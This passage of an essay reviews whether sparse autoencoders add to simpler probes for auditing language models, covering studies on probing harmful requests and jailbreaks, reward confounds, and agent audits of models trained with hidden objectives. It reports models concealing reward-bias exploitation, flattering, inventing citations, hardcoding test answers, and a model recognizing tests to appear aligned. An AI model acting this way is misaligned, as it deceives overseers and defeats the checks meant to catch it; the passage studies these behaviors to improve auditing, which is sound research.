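The other difficulty is getting enough careful judgments. A developer who could easily get them for every training example would have used them as the feedback. An audit needs far fewer, and for tasks that people can judge well given enough time, a sample of a few hundred might be feasible. For tasks that nobody can judge well, the right-hand column of the table cannot be filled in.

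## Whether sparse autoencoders add anything to simpler checks

Marks and Abdullah's group probed sparse autoencoder features instead of a model's raw activations, mainly so that a person could understand the result. If the features have accurate descriptions, a developer can see, for example, that the predicted feedback depends on a feature for criticism.

This benefit depends on the SAE finding features that the language model uses, and Marks and colleagues concede that it may not. They cite three reports from 2024. One, co-written by their co-author Clement Neo, found that SAEs can merge separate features, as if "red" and "square" had become a single feature for red squares. Another found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 features describing a game board. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features,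 and the SAEs recovered 9% of them. Synthetic data may be a poor guide to language models, but nobody can run the same check on a language model without a list of its true features.

Probes on raw activations would still support the paper's main claims, so the sparse autoencoder is optional. It is worth the extra effort only if it makes the results easier to understand or reveals something a simpler method would miss.

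### Detecting a property with a name

When researchers know what they are looking for and have labeled examples, ordinary linear probes have mostly done better than SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on the front page. Their ordinary probes used the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

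They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They imitated a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. Training probes on many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have made the method look better than it is. When the practitioner could also choose SAE probes, one of them did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

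The experimenters expected SAEs to help when the training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabeled or unlike the test data, because a probe that sees only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. On average, SAEs didn't help in any of these conditions. In two cases, a developer who trusted a feature's description would also have misunderstood the probe. A feature described as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts, but only 0.64 after the experimenters translated the texts into French. Another feature identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

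In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests, then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) not used in training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of about 0.999. A probe limited to about 20 SAE features did almost as well on data like the training set but clearly worse on the new data.

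Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes lost about 0.001 AUC on the training data and 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data, so the SAEs had discarded information that mattered for generalizing. The same kind of loss could mislead Marks and Abdullah's group. If an SAE dropped part of what a language model had learned about the feedback, their probe would register a divergence that the language model didn't have.

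These two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But Smith and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which used probes to detect deception, also found linear probes better than SAE probes.

Both groups did find SAEs useful for debugging datasets. While inspecting features, Smith and colleagues noticed that only their harmless prompts contained questions, which would have let a probe succeed by detecting questions rather than harm. They cleaned the data before training the ordinary probes, so the SAEs contributed to those probes' success. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated AI-written from human text mostly by responding to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a period. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation.

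A person can interpret an ordinary probe by looking at the texts that activate it most, which weakens the paper's main argument for using SAEs. The one remaining advantage of an SAE is that it can split a mixture into several features, whereas a linear probe gives only a single direction.

SAEs also did well in one test relevant to faulty feedback. In a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, about 25% of the labels are wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabeled sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. The SAE had learned its features without those labels, so it was less likely to reproduce their mistakes. A developer who suspects the feedback is faulty might want such a method, although this result comes from one feature on one dataset.

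### Features that track the form of an answer

An accurate prediction of reward can still be based on the wrong property. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues collected solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labeled 1,000 solutions with rewards of at least 2 "good" and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 "bad", then trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed these solutions.

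A selected set of SAE features separated the good solutions from the bad ones cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (scores are near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly distinct ones). However, the features could be distinguishing finished solutions from unfinished ones rather than good reasoning from bad, which is the confound the title refers to. Among the good solutions, 99% put a final answer in a box and all closed their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones.

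As a check, Nagilla and colleagues trained a classifier on counts of words and short phrases, without activations. It reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether it closed the reasoning section and whether it boxed an answer averaged 0.70, though with a wide spread. The silhouette score was also biased, because the experimenters chose features that separated the classes and then measured the separation on the same data. Without that selection, the score was 0.005. An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't separate the classes at all.

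The experimenters trained their own SAE for only 500 steps, so the study is weak evidence about well-trained SAEs. It is stronger evidence that a simple control is useful. The same word-counting classifier would be a useful check on the authors' near-perfect results on helpfulness and toxicity. If it separated their positive and negative rewrites as well as the probes did, the probes' accuracy would be little evidence of what RLHF had changed.

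### Searching for an unknown objective

An auditor looking for an objective that nobody intended has no labels to train a probe on. SAEs don't need labels, so their best chance of adding something is in this kind of search.

The closest large test of the proposal from Luke Marks and Abdullah's group is an audit that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. (Its lead author was Samuel Marks, not Luke Marks.) The experimenters trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). The test resembles the situation that worries Luke Marks and Abdullah's group, because the model could earn a high reward for reasons its users would not endorse, and asking it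 directly was unlikely to reveal them.

The audit shows that people can find a concealed objective, but it is less informative about what SAEs added. The study also tried methods that need no access to activations. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what it has learned not to say as an assistant. Four teams are too few to show how much each method contributed, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test.

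Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show each of 14 behaviors, including flattery, secretly favoring Russia's interests and inventing citations. Half of the 56 models learned from documents describing the behavior and half from example conversations. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger form of that training. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

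Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additions had a helper model write many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0% when these were fragments of raw text for the tested model to continue, and to 51.6% when they were the opening words of that model's own replies.

SAEs did help in one case. When the agent could only chat with a model that was biased against AI regulation, it noticed the bias in one of 16 attempts. With an SAE it succeeded 8 times, because features for AI governance and criticism of government gave it a subject to ask about. But it succeeded 15 times when it had the model continue raw text, and 15 times when it supplied the opening words of the model's replies. It succeeded 14 times with another method of reading activations, an activation oracle, which is a language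 model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tested for this kind of cheating. A more capable agent or a human expert might have done better.

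The SAE tool also had limitations. It showed the agent features from 50 generic prompts rather than from prompts written to test a particular suspicion. The company Goodfire had trained the SAE for the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for things that the later training introduced. Marks and Abdullah's group avoided that problem by training their SAEs on the fine-tuned model. AuditBench is therefore fairly strong evidence against giving a small agent an off-the-shelf SAE, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

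It also gives reason for caution about the 2025 audit. Models trained on documents were easier to investigate, and Anthropic's team had used similar training. On the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Unplanned objectives could be harder still to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, but an objective that emerged gradually over a long RLHF run might leave more scattered traces. The auditor also wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. The benchmark counts ten guesses as a success if one is correct, but a developer auditing a real model would have to test all ten. False leads can also hinder an audit. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' activations to make them more honest,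 the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

### One tool among several

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because of their results. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring mysterious failures, but they thought the field had invested too much in them, since a major advance should have clearly beaten simple methods more often. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanied the 113-task study, also leaves open the possibility that future SAEs could succeed where current ones have not.

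Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, had once hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025, he no longer expected this. "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out," he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that month, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He also saw no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees that some people want from the field, but he still hoped that partial understanding would be useful alongside other techniques.

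That December his team turned this view into advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a measurable task and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends more complicated methods only after these fail. By that standard, Marks and Abdullah's group should have begun with a probe on raw activations and added an SAE once they had found something that needed explaining.

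The team's advice is not an argument against looking inside models. One of its main examples is a pre-deployment audit in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. This is good evidence for Abdullah's worry that a model can look more aligned than it is. It also shows how activations can help when more tests of the same kind would not.

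The leading AI companies now have a stronger reason to read activations than they did when Abdullah made this case, because the simplest check, reading what a model writes, is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

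Anthropic has also developed an alternative to SAEs that replaces the list of features with ordinary text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with these descriptions also did better than those with the baseline tools.

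A written description is easier to use than a list of features, and it does more to meet the authors' aim of explaining activations in terms a person can understand. But it carries a similar risk. A fluent description could still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.
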